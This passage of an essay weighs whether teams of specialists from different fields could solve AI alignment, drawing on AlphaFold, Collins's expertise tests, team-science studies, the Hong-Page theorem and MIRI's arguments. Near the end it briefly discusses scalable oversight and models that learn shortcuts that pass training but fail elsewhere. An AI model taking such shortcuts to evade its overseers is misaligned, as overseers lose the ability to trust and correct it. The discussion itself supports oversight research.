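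DeepMind's earlier system, which won the 2018 contest, treated a table of distances between amino acids as an image. Image networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most to one another. That suits photographs, but two amino acids at opposite ends of a chain can touch once the protein folds. For the new version, the team dropped this assumption and built knowledge about proteins into several parts of the network.

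The main clue came from evolution. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so positions that change together across related species are probably close in space. AlphaFold 2 takes in a table of related sequences and keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It uses each table to update the other 48 times, so patterns in the sequences can change its estimate of which amino acids are close together, and that estimate can change how it interprets the sequences.

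If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. The network therefore updates its entry for A and C using the entries that link each of them to a third amino acid. Its design makes this geometric rule easy to learn but doesn't strictly enforce it.

The team used chemistry in the last stage, where the network places the amino acids in space. The bonds within each piece of backbone have nearly fixed lengths and angles, so the network moves and turns each piece as a rigid unit. Real chains don't break, but keeping the pieces connected would have made learning harder, because adjusting one part of a protein would drag the rest along with it. The team let the chain break while the network was working, added a penalty for breaks late in training, and used a conventional physics program to clean up the final structure. Someone who knew only protein physics might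 have insisted on an unbroken chain throughout, and someone who knew only machine learning might not have known what to repair afterwards.

Jumper had done research in both of the main fields and was much more than a go-between, so the case supports teams with a strong integrator better than it supports teams of pure specialists. When the team's members disagreed about a design, they could train both versions and compare the predictions with known structures. An alignment team would lack this advantage, because nobody has a collection of correct answers for systems more capable than their supervisors.

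### Solved cases are a biased sample

The two cases show how specialists can combine their knowledge, but not how often it works. People remember Donohue because the double helix model was right. If 100 mixed teams attempt hard problems and five succeed, a historian can probably find a helpful specialist on each of the five. The other 95 teams may have had equally helpful specialists, or specialists whose confident corrections were wrong, but few people write books about teams that failed.

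Larger studies have a version of the same problem. Jonathon Cummings, who studies teams at Duke University, points out that research based on published papers leaves out every team that never published. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, adds that the number of authors can also misrepresent a team's size. A paper with five authors may come from a project that nine people worked on, because some members left and others replaced them.

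### Interactional expertise and the integrator

An integrator who has to notice clashes needs to follow specialists' arguments but may not need to be able to do their research. The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to contribute to it. He tested the idea on himself after decades of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space). He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments.

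In the original test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins, who isn't a physicist, answered them, and so did a second physicist in the field. Nine other physicists then received both sets of answers without names and had to say which set was Collins's. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven said they couldn't tell and two mistook Collins for the real physicist.

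By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and he ran a larger test to see how much he had forgotten. This test had eight questions, and more kinds of people answered them. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals from three sets of markers.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists | Marked by Collins |
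|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave their colleagues, and far more than they gave the astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department as some of the specialists. One of these astronomers and astrophysicists had a degree in physics and had relied on seminars, papers read for committees and popular articles, but that wasn't enough to score as well as Collins.

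The marking matters at least as much for an integrator. Collins could tell the specialists' answers from the weaker ones, as the specialists could, but the two social scientists without his experience gave everybody about the same score. An integrator who knew as little as those two would find a good economist and a bad one equally convincing.

Collins's knowledge had also gone out of date. He marked the physicists down on a question about why someone would build a detector underground because he thought their explanation was wrong. His own explanation had been right ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds. He thought a short conversation could fix gaps like this, but he found it much harder to keep track of which people to take seriously. Of 45 physicists who emailed about a newly detected signal in the first two days, he roughly knew only 20.

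That knowledge of people can decide a technical question. By 1996, Joe Weber's colleagues had come to reject the detections claimed by this pioneer of the field. That year he published a paper reporting new evidence. When Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. The others had dismissed it because they no longer trusted Weber. The paper looked respectable, and an outsider who went by the text alone might have taken it for a major discovery.

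An integrator probably needs more than a reading course in each field. Collins spent about ten years going to nearly every conference and workshop the physicists held. An integrator in a small team should learn faster because she would talk with specialists every day, but if she talks to only one economist, she will learn his views without learning what other economists think of them.

The tests are limited because they covered only one sociologist, Collins, who was unusually committed and designed the study of his own expertise. He had to give explanations in words, but he didn't have to find a contradiction between gravitational-wave physics and another science, as an integrator would.

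### The arithmetic of coordination

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* - 1)/2 pairs, so four specialists make 6 pairs and forty people make 780. If each pair of specialists understands each other with probability 0.9, independently of the other pairs, the chance that all 6 pairs do is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the four communicate only through a fifth person, an integrator, the chance that all 4 links work is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

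These figures are only an illustration. They treat understanding as all or nothing, and they assume that one person's bad explanation doesn't make the next misunderstanding more likely. They also overstate the benefit of having an integrator. A message from one specialist to another passes through two links when it goes through her, so it arrives intact 81% of the time instead of 90%. If she misunderstands something important, there may be nobody else able to notice. She also needs to understand each specialist nearly as well as they understand one another, because the team does better without her if her links work less than about 85% of the time.

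The calculation also assumes that no misunderstandings get corrected. Suppose the four specialists have no integrator but catch and correct half of them. Each pair then succeeds with probability 0.95, and all 6 pairs succeed about 74% of the time. That is a bigger improvement than adding the integrator made, though a team could do both.

Neither arrangement works for forty people if everyone's understanding matters. Even with a single integrator, the chance that all 40 links work is about 1.5%. A group that size has to divide its work so that most pairs never need to understand each other, so the first step, splitting the problem, matters much more than it does for a team of four.

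### Studies of universities and disciplines

Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied how research projects cope with these difficulties. Their earliest study, from 2005, covered 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others. Projects whose leaders came from more universities were worse coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing the distant researchers together in person helped slightly.

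Cummings and Kiesler (2007) then studied 491 collaborations in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. They found that projects did better when the researchers divided up responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities coordinated less in these ways, and in a statistical analysis the researchers attributed those projects' poorer outcomes to that shortfall. Distance seems to have done harm largely because people didn't do the extra coordination it required.

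Differences in discipline do make collaboration harder, however. In a 2008 analysis of 3,911 pairs of collaborators, also in the NESCent collection, Cummings and Kiesler found that pairs who had worked together before had stronger working ties and were harmed less by distance and differences in discipline. Four strangers from four fields may therefore work together less well on their first project than on their second.

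In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before a project with those five to nine years after it began. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group covered more disciplines or more institutions.

These findings are fairly encouraging for a handful of specialists in one building, but less so for a large interdisciplinary network spread over many universities. However, in his 2018 review, Cummings classed the 2005 and 2007 studies as weak evidence about causes and the 2013 study as moderate. He found no published study of science teams with strong evidence about the effects of team size, because nobody had randomly assigned scientists to larger and smaller teams. Projects that span many universities may also be harder from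 the start.

### What the National Academies found

The best-supported findings come from research on teams in general. A century of studies in many industries links good results to coordination, sharing information, managing conflict, a shared understanding of the task, and members knowing who knows what. The National Academies concluded that effective teams don't emerge naturally. Different kinds of expertise also seem to help. In one combined analysis of earlier studies, teams that included people from different parts of a company, such as marketing and finance, consistently performed better.

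It is much less clear how far this applies to science. Few researchers have studied science teams on a medium or large scale, partly for lack of funding and partly because, as the National Academies note, scientists are often reluctant to be studied. Some findings also conflict. General research on teams had found that new members can improve innovation, but a citation study of science teams found that newcomers tended to hurt the performance of small teams.

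The evidence for particular remedies is thinner still, and the National Academies describe much of it as "anecdotal or correlational". Team charters, in which members write down their goals, roles and rules for settling disputes, are a popular example. Most studies of them used students or teams outside science, and found better communication and cohesion but usually no direct improvement in performance. Two short workshops for university staff left participants feeling readier to collaborate and more trusting, but no clearer about their roles or goals. Another programme had scientists draw shared diagrams of a problem to help them combine their ideas, which is close to what an alignment team would need to do. It changed some attitudes, but nobody has tested it rigorously.

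The evidence for meeting in person is mixed. The National Academies report a consensus that face-to-face work is more effective, especially for solving problems and building trust. But *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams*, a survey of biologists, mathematicians, physicists and sociologists, found that neither meetings nor phone calls significantly reduced the problems scientists reported. Those who used email reported fewer coordination problems. Teams in trouble may hold more meetings, which would hide any benefit.

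The National Academies also call teams that cross disciplines, organisations or distances "particularly effective", which is hard to reconcile with Cummings and Kiesler's results on universities. The Academies cautiously suggest that work across disciplines may need integrators, generalists who can help the others communicate, but they cite no experiment that compares science teams with and without one.

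## When a mixed group outperforms its best member

Specialists who communicate well can still do worse together than the best of them would have done alone, for example if the others talk her out of a good idea. A team is worth the effort of coordinating only if the other members find improvements that its best member would miss. The most famous argument that they will is a theorem about variety by Hong and Page (2004). In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they concluded that a group picked at random can beat a group made up of the best individuals.

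### Hong and Page's theorem

Suppose a team is looking for the best solution in a finite set. A function *V* gives every solution a value, and a single solution, *z*, has the highest. A solver starts at some solution *x*, searches in her own way, and stops at a solution *φ*(*x*) when she can't find anything better. She never ends up with something worse, so *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*). Her ability is the average of *V*(*φ*(*x*)) over all starting points.

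The theorem has four main conditions:

1. All members value solutions alike, so the same *V* applies to everyone.
2. No member always finds the optimum. For every *φ* there is an *x* with *φ*(*x*) ≠ *z*.
3. From every other solution, some member can improve. For every *x* ≠ *z* there is a *φ* with *φ*(*x*) ≠ *x*.
4. One kind of solver is better on average than every other kind.

The members can take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. The group stops only when it reaches a solution that none of them can improve.

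A small example shows why variety helps. Five designs for a safety test, A to E, are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. The table shows where two machine learning researchers and an economist stop when they start from each design.

| | From A | From B | From C | From D | From E | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher 1 | D | D | E | D | E | 88 |
| Machine learning researcher 2 | D | D | D | D | E | 84 |
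| Economist | A | B | C | E | E | 64 |

The two machine learning researchers are the strongest individuals, but both get stuck at D. As a pair they average 88, the same as the better of them alone. The economist is much weaker and can improve only one design, D. If she works with either researcher, the pair reaches E from every starting point and averages 100.

The theorem concerns large numbers of solvers, drawn from a pool of different kinds in which the same kind can be drawn many times. With probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and a larger *N* such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best *N*₁ out of *N* solvers drawn at random.

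The proof has two parts, one for each group. Suppose the rarest kind of solver has a probability *m* of coming up in each draw. By condition 3, some kind of solver can move on from any given wrong solution, so the chance that *n* random solvers all get stuck there is at most (1 - *m*)^*n*. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so a large random group almost always reaches *z*. If *N* is large enough, the best kind of solver turns up at least *N*₁ times, and the "best" group consists entirely of copies of that solver. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than a single copy, which sometimes fails by condition 2.

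Hong and Page also ran a simulation with more realistic group sizes. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three jump lengths between 1 and 12, which it tried in a fixed order, moving whenever a jump led to a higher value. Over 50 runs, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. In a typical run, the best individual averaged 87.3, so both kinds of group beat their best member. But the worst individual averaged 84.3, only three points less, so choosing a group at random sacrificed very little ability in this simulation.

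### Thompson's criticism

Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected.

The mistake concerns ties. Suppose two mediocre solutions have the same value, one solver always moves from the first to the second, and another always moves back. Condition 3 holds as written, because somebody moves from each of them, but nobody makes progress. Thompson gave a counterexample with four solutions and three solvers. An easy repair is to assume that no two solutions have equal value.

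She uses a die to explain why the corrected theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws will include all six faces about 99.9% of the time, so a random group of fifty almost certainly contains all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will produce far more than fifty copies of solver 1, so the best fifty are all solver 1. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every solver, including the best, with fifty copies of the best one. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and the theorem doesn't cover teams with room for only some of the six.

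Thompson also argued that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. If the second-best point on the circle is too far from the best one for anyone to jump, every solver gets stuck there, which violates condition 3. She thought the random groups did well because of their randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. To test this, she built groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the typical random group.

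The replies were strongest on this last point. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' jumps position by position, so it treats someone who tries jumps of 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from someone who tries 9, 5 and 6, even though both use the same three jumps. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues built groups that covered as many different jump lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. Singer argues the point more generally in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he thinks her discussion of randomness is valuable.

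The repaired theorem is valid, but Thompson is right that it gives little guidance on hiring. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson interprets the result more modestly, saying Hong and Page's model shows that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. Many people assume that every team is like a relay team, for which a coach should pick the fastest runners.

### Simulations that reward expertise

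The simulation has a more serious problem than the one Thompson identified. Its values are random, so finding a good solution doesn't help anyone find a better one, and nobody can be skilled at that kind of search. Grim and colleagues describe the best solvers as the "luckiest", because their jumps happen to suit one particular circle. They have no advantage on a new circle, whereas an economist can apply knowledge of contracts to new contracts.

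Grim and colleagues therefore made the circle smoother. They placed random values every few points and drew straight lines between them, so that a solver could climb towards a peak. Solvers who did well on one such circle now tended to do well on others. When the random values were more than about four points apart, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, though only by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 with a spacing of six). When the researchers allowed jumps of up to 24 points instead of 12, the random groups won again, even with a spacing of eight. They also tried groups of three, six and nine, and smaller groups favoured the best solvers.

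In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) explained how the random groups in the original simulation won. In nearly half of the cases, the ten members of a random group had all twelve jump lengths between them, so they could search almost everything within reach. Reijula and Kuorikoski then added a staircase of rising values that solvers with the right jumps could climb. Groups chosen for ability did better when they were small and the staircase required few different jumps, while varied groups did slightly better when they were large and the staircase required many.

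A few specialists working on alignment would be a small group facing a complex problem, so these results are evidence both for and against them. They also couldn't rely on near-exhaustive search, because four people can't cover nearly every approach to alignment.

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) uses a simpler model that doesn't fill the strong team with clones. Suppose there are 20 possible skills, and a problem is harder when fewer of them help. Two people who share the same two skills, each at strength 0.7, have a combined strength of 0.91 in both. Two weaker people who have two skills each, with no overlap and all at strength 0.5, cover four skills. If only one of the 20 skills helps, the weaker pair makes progress 10% of the time and the stronger pair 9.1%. If all 20 help, the stronger pair makes progress 99% of the time and the weaker pair 94%. Variety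 matters more on the harder problem in this model, although the weaker pair's lead there is small.

That model assumes that one useful skill is enough. Geller and Misiurewicz also consider a security problem in which defenders have to stop every line of attack, which seems closer to alignment if capable systems exploit any gap. Suppose two defenders each have ten skills at a strength of 0.7. They stop an attack along five random lines 17% of the time if their skills don't overlap, but only 1% of the time if they have the same ten skills. Even 17% is a poor defence. Raising every strength to 0.9 would increase the 17% to 59%, so a team in this position needs skills that are both varied and strong.

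Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the theorem's conclusion. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proves that ability trumps diversity in much the same framework. It compares a fully diverse group with a more able but much less diverse one. It also lets members disagree, so one person can undo another's suggestion and leave the group deadlocked.

### Do the conditions hold for alignment?

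The condition that no member always finds the optimum surely holds, since nobody has solved alignment. It is much less certain that, for every design that falls short, some member can improve it. If the missing idea comes from computer security and the team consists of an economist, a philosopher, a decision theorist and a machine learning researcher, they may all get stuck at the same place. The theorem avoids this problem by adding solvers until the group includes every kind, which a small team can't do.

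The most doubtful condition is that all members value solutions alike. In the model, everyone can see exactly how good each solution is, but specialists in different fields often disagree about that. A machine learning researcher might prefer the design that makes current models obey genuine stop requests more often. An economist might prefer one with a worse record but a guarantee about unexpected abilities, and a philosopher might reject both because they ignore people who don't own the system.

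In the example with five designs, suppose the machine learning researchers think E is worse than D. If they can veto a change, the team stays at D and the economist contributes nothing. If anyone can make a change, the economist moves the team to E, the researchers move it back, and the relay never ends.

The members could also agree on a goal but be unable to tell whether a change achieves it. Suppose a mixed team proposes 100 changes to a design, 5 of which are improvements, and the members judge each change correctly 80% of the time. They will accept 4 of the good changes and 19 of the 95 bad ones. A more varied team will probably think of more changes, but that only helps if it can recognise the good ones. In Hong and Page's model the team can always do this, so extra ideas never do harm.

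Parts of alignment come closer to meeting the condition. People can agree in advance to count how often an AI system obeys signed requests, or to accept a theorem if its proof is correct. The model applies more plausibly to those parts than to the choice between a measured success rate and a guarantee.

### Tasks with answers that people can prove

Psychologists have studied the same issue in real groups under the name *demonstrability*, which is how easily someone who has the right answer can prove it to the rest of the group. Patrick Laughlin of the University of Illinois and Alan Ellis set out four requirements for it in 1986. Members need a shared system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when they see it. Whoever has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

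Laughlin and colleagues (2006) used a task that meets all four. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, people propose an equation in letters and get the result in letters. They then guess what a letter stands for and learn whether they are right. The aim is to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. One trick is to ask for the sum of all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the answer reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. Many people wouldn't think of this, but anyone can see that it works once somebody explains it.

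In the experiment, 760 students worked alone or in groups of two, three, four or five. Laughlin and colleagues compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working alone, which is a much harder standard than the average individual. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best individuals and proposed more complex equations. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five had no clear advantage over groups of three. This is good evidence that a very small group can outperform its best member, at least on this kind of problem. The students weren't specialists in different fields, though, so the experiment shows the benefit of several people working together more than the benefit of varied knowledge.

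Logic puzzles show a similar pattern. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". *Making better decisions in groups* reports that 10-20% of individuals get it right, compared with about 70% of groups. Even if each person has a 20% chance, a group of five will include someone with the right answer only 67% of the time. So if the groups had five or fewer members, discussion probably led some of them to an answer that no member had at the start.

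The advantage can disappear when nobody can prove the answer. Suppose each of five people has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer over a single wrong one. If anyone who is right can convince the others, the group succeeds 92% of the time. If they decide by majority vote, it succeeds 32% of the time, less often than one person alone, and adding more people lowers the rate further. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members don't interact, concludes that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate.

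People have also tested Hong and Page's prediction directly, with mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues found that diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tackled an abstract statistical problem. Averaging the guesses about marbles cancels out errors in opposite directions, but most people may make the same mistake on a statistical problem, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

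Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the group's members as well as the problem. An economist can prove a theorem about contracts to other economists, but a philosopher on her team who can't follow the proof has to take her word for it, as Watson took Donohue's word about the shapes of the DNA bases. With a working knowledge of one another's fields, team members could check more of these answers themselves, which may be one reason patents from teams with broader members do slightly better. It wouldn't help with claims that no expert can prove yet, such as the claim that a training method will still work on systems more capable than their supervisors.

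### What publication records say about teams

Laboratory tasks take minutes or hours and have known answers. Publication records cover real research but contain only rough measures of success. In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans reported that small teams are more disruptive than large ones, based on more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. The finding remains uncertain because of the dispute over reference lists.

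Other researchers have found the same pattern, with exceptions. *Beginner's Charm* finds it in teams with few first-time authors, but finds a weaker one in teams with many. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, attribute 75-85% of the link between team size and disruption to how much collaboration helps in each field. However, they infer this benefit from how common each team size is in a field, so two teams of the same size in the same field get the same score however well they work together. Their estimates do suggest that the fields relevant to alignment have different habits, since the estimated benefit was greatest for groups of about four in physics and for people working alone in philosophy.

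In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 140,000 papers whose authors had stated what each person did. They measured the share of each team that conceived and designed the experiments. As that share rose, citations first increased and then fell, and the papers became less disruptive. This gives some support to the view that a decisive idea comes from one or two people. However, three quarters of the papers were in medicine or biomedical research, where a large team may need only a few people to design the study.

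Team size doesn't show whether the members bring different knowledge. In *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in 260 million papers. They used co-authorships from the previous five years to count the separate communities each team brought together, and divided that count by team size to get its *structural diversity*. If three members of a five-person team have published together and the other two have published with no one on the team, there are three communities and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Five people who haven't published with each other score 1, even if they are all machine learning researchers.

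Teams with more structural diversity wrote more disruptive papers. After adjusting for field, year, team size and several other factors, a one standard deviation increase in structural diversity was associated with a disruption score 0.025 standard deviations higher. The association was stronger in larger teams, so structural diversity may offset some of the disadvantage of size.

The effect is very small. If disruption scores followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.025 standard deviations would raise a typical paper's chance of being above average from 50% to 51%. The statistical model, including all the adjustments, explains 1.4% of the variance between papers. Peng and colleagues nevertheless call structural diversity a "powerful and robust predictor". Structural diversity does explain 62% of the variation in one of their graphs, but each point on that graph is the average of a huge number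 of papers, and averaging removes nearly all the differences between individual papers.

Peng and colleagues also compared computer science papers matched on other characteristics, and the most structurally diverse quarter of teams scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than the least diverse quarter. They then studied a 2012 change at the US National Science Foundation that made it easier to fund projects across several institutions. Over the next two years, both structural diversity and disruption rose among the papers it funded. This second analysis had no comparison group, and the researchers don't treat it as firm evidence of cause and effect. Their main adjustments also leave out the number of references, which can change a disruption score by itself. Citing a wider mix of disciplines accounted for only about 18% of the association between structural diversity and disruption, so most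 of it may have little to do with combining fields.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013) studied combinations of ideas more directly, by comparing how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list appeared together with how often it would by chance. Across 17.9 million papers, those that combined mostly very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to add unusual pairs to familiar material. This fits a specialist team with a strong base in one field better than one that mixes four fields equally. But an author can cite two distant journals without combining ideas from them.

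Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, studied 273,109 papers based on work at large facilities such as particle accelerators, where visiting scientists bring the questions and staff scientists know the machines. The papers were most novel when visitors and staff led the work together in fairly equal numbers. Visitors new to a facility also gained a lot from staff in a supporting role, but experienced visitors benefited only when staff helped lead. An economist who joins an alignment team may likewise add more if she helps choose the problem than if she only answers questions about contracts.

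### Averages and one very hard problem

Even a strong average effect would be weak evidence about alignment, because these records mostly describe ordinary papers on problems their authors expected to make progress on. "Highly cited" often means the top 5%, which is 13 million of 260 million papers, and a solution to alignment would be far rarer than that.

A type of team that produces slightly worse papers on average can still be more likely to produce an extraordinary one if its results vary more. Suppose the quality of papers by narrow teams follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while mixed teams have an average of -0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If solving a very hard problem takes a quality of 4, a narrow team succeeds about 3 times in 100,000 attempts and a mixed team about 3 times in 10,000. The mixed team is ten times as likely to succeed,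 but someone comparing only averages would choose the narrow one. If narrow teams' results varied more instead, they would be more likely to succeed. In either case, a difference of 0.025 in the average would hardly matter.

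## Whether alignment work can be divided and judged

A mixed team that occasionally has an extraordinary idea is useful only if someone can recognize the idea as extraordinary. The best-known arguments against relying on outside specialists come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both at MIRI. Yudkowsky doubts that such specialists would do good alignment work or recognize it when they saw it. Soares doubts that adding researchers, even very able ones, brings a solution much closer.

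### Talent, money and judgement

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. A few points near the end, about the people who work on alignment, mix claims about talent, money and judgement that need separate answers.

Yudkowsky argues that someone who is brilliant in a field with quick feedback may not be brilliant in a field without it. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan was good. Yudkowsky expects the first serious alignment failure to leave no chance to try again, so a researcher whose method fails only on systems more capable than people may find out too late. He thinks the work depends on a rare ability to notice fatal difficulties without anyone pointing them out, and he admits he can't explain or teach it. His test for a core researcher is whether that person could have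 written his list of these difficulties unprompted, which apparently nobody had done.

This is a poor test, because it partly measures how much someone resembles Yudkowsky. A researcher might disagree with half the list and be right. Yudkowsky concedes that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and that very able people who are young, interested and well read have a better chance than a random stranger. In his picture of a world that survives, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. So he doesn't think outsiders are incapable of learning the subject.

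Yudkowsky writes that nobody can pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work, mostly because he thinks the recruits couldn't tell good work from bad, and funders couldn't either unless he supervised them. He believes the field cannot recognise real progress. Researchers, he argues, pick problems on which they can appear to succeed because this gets them papers and grants, and another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

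If he is right about judgement, both specialist teams and a lone polymath would struggle, since someone who solved alignment alone would still have to convince companies and governments full of people who know less. Yudkowsky somewhat prefers promising large rewards that are paid after good work is done. This removes the need to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to recognise success.

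Yudkowsky is more optimistic about carrying out a solution than about finding one. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work. Ordinary specialists could presumably do much of that building, but he doesn't think they can be expected to find those ideas.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

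Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't *stack*, meaning that four times as many of them won't finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that anyone with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. His examples are Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, whose programmes hardly speed one another up. He had tried several times to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed. He doesn't blame them, since he thinks new fields often grow this way, but he worries that recruiting more researchers may not save much time.

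He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every researcher's path would succeed but take 30 years, so a thousand researchers would take as long as one.

The conclusion changes a lot if paths differ in length. Suppose each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely, and the lengths are independent. One path still takes 30 years on average. With *n* paths, the chance that all of them take longer than *t* years is ((50 - *t*)/40)^*n*, and adding this up over the possible values of *t* gives an expected time to the first success of

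10 + 40/(*n* + 1)

One reply to Soares uses a more optimistic model, in which each path has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With *n* paths, the expected time until one succeeds is 30/*n*, so researchers working separately save as much time as they would if their work stacked perfectly.

| Number of paths | Every path takes 30 years | Between 10 and 50 years | Same chance every year |
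|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 3 | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 9 | 30 years | 14 years | 3.3 years |

The optimistic model is hard to believe because it assumes a path is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its thirtieth, which ignores the time people need to learn and build things first. The middle column seems more realistic. There, adding paths shortens the wait a great deal at first, but never to less than the 10 years that even the fastest path needs. If AI companies build superintelligence in five years, every path in that model is too slow.

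Many paths may also lead nowhere, which makes extra researchers more valuable than Soares's model suggests. If only one path in ten leads to a solution, a single researcher has a 10% chance of choosing a good one, while nine researchers choosing independently have a 61% chance that at least one of them will. But their choices may not be independent. If all nine learned the subject from the same few essays, they may make the same mistake.

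These numbers all depend on people recognising a finished solution. Suppose each of the nine paths ends in a proposal, and half of the proposals are wrong. People who can tell which are right wait about 18 years on average for the first correct one, while those who can't tell will adopt the first proposal after about 14 years and be wrong half the time. A single path would have taken 30 years, so the eight additional researchers bring the decision forward by 16 years without making it more likely to be right. In practice the first proposal would probably be worse than average, since a solution that only looks finished is quicker to produce. Yudkowsky's objection about judgement is therefore more basic than Soares's about stacking.

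Soares's five examples are also weak evidence about specialist teams. Each is a person with a view of the whole problem, so it isn't surprising that they disagree about where to go. An economist who joins a team to work out one kind of contract doesn't need a rival vision. Soares thinks that collaborators and support staff might roughly double a visionary's speed. In the middle column, that would cut the average time for one path from 30 years to 15, which is as much as starting six more paths from scratch would. A team of five that doubles its leader's speed would then be a better use of people than five solo visionaries, who would need about 17 years.

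Another person who replied to Soares thought the nature of the problem was mostly responsible, but partly blamed habit. They said alignment researchers often prefer to reinvent ideas in their own terms, whereas academic journals make people build on earlier work. One critic suggested that Soares may also have failed because managing a team is difficult and good researchers aren't necessarily good at it, in which case a better manager might succeed.

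### Irving's case for new disciplines

Geoffrey Irving's October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view. The talk argues that researchers have approached alignment from only a few angles, so a newcomer has a better chance of finding an idea that transforms the field than they would in a mature one. Irving's background is partly in theoretical computer science, and he takes his examples from there. One is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly and grew from the realisation that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

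Another of his examples, the *PCP theorem*, is about judging. It shows that people can rewrite any proof of a certain broad kind so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. If the claim is false, the checker catches the error at least half the time. After 20 independent checks, a false proof gets through less than once in a million attempts. The theorem shows how one idea can change what a weak judge can do, but its use for alignment is limited because someone must first state the claim formally.

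One objection is that Irving's examples, too, are all successes, whereas most hard problems in computer science did not become easy. The small number of approaches to alignment could mean that people have overlooked good ones or that few exist.

Irving doesn't expect one idea to be enough. He describes how *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people supervise AI work they could not check unaided, might combine with methods that look inside a model. Oversight methods judge a system by its outputs, so the system may learn a shortcut that works in training and fails elsewhere. Researchers who examine the model's internal workings might catch the shortcut, but they still need human judgements about which behaviour is good or bad, and oversight can supply them. Neither group has to do the other's research, though somebody has to work out which judgements each internal method needs. Irving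 wants the Alignment Project to help with this by showing researchers where their work connects to that of others.

He also wants alignment researchers to write down problems in the language of each discipline, along with what each formal version captures and what it leaves out. An outsider could then start on a problem without first learning the whole subject. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint that outsiders don't know where the real difficulties are, as long as the people who write the problems do.

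### Which people suit which world

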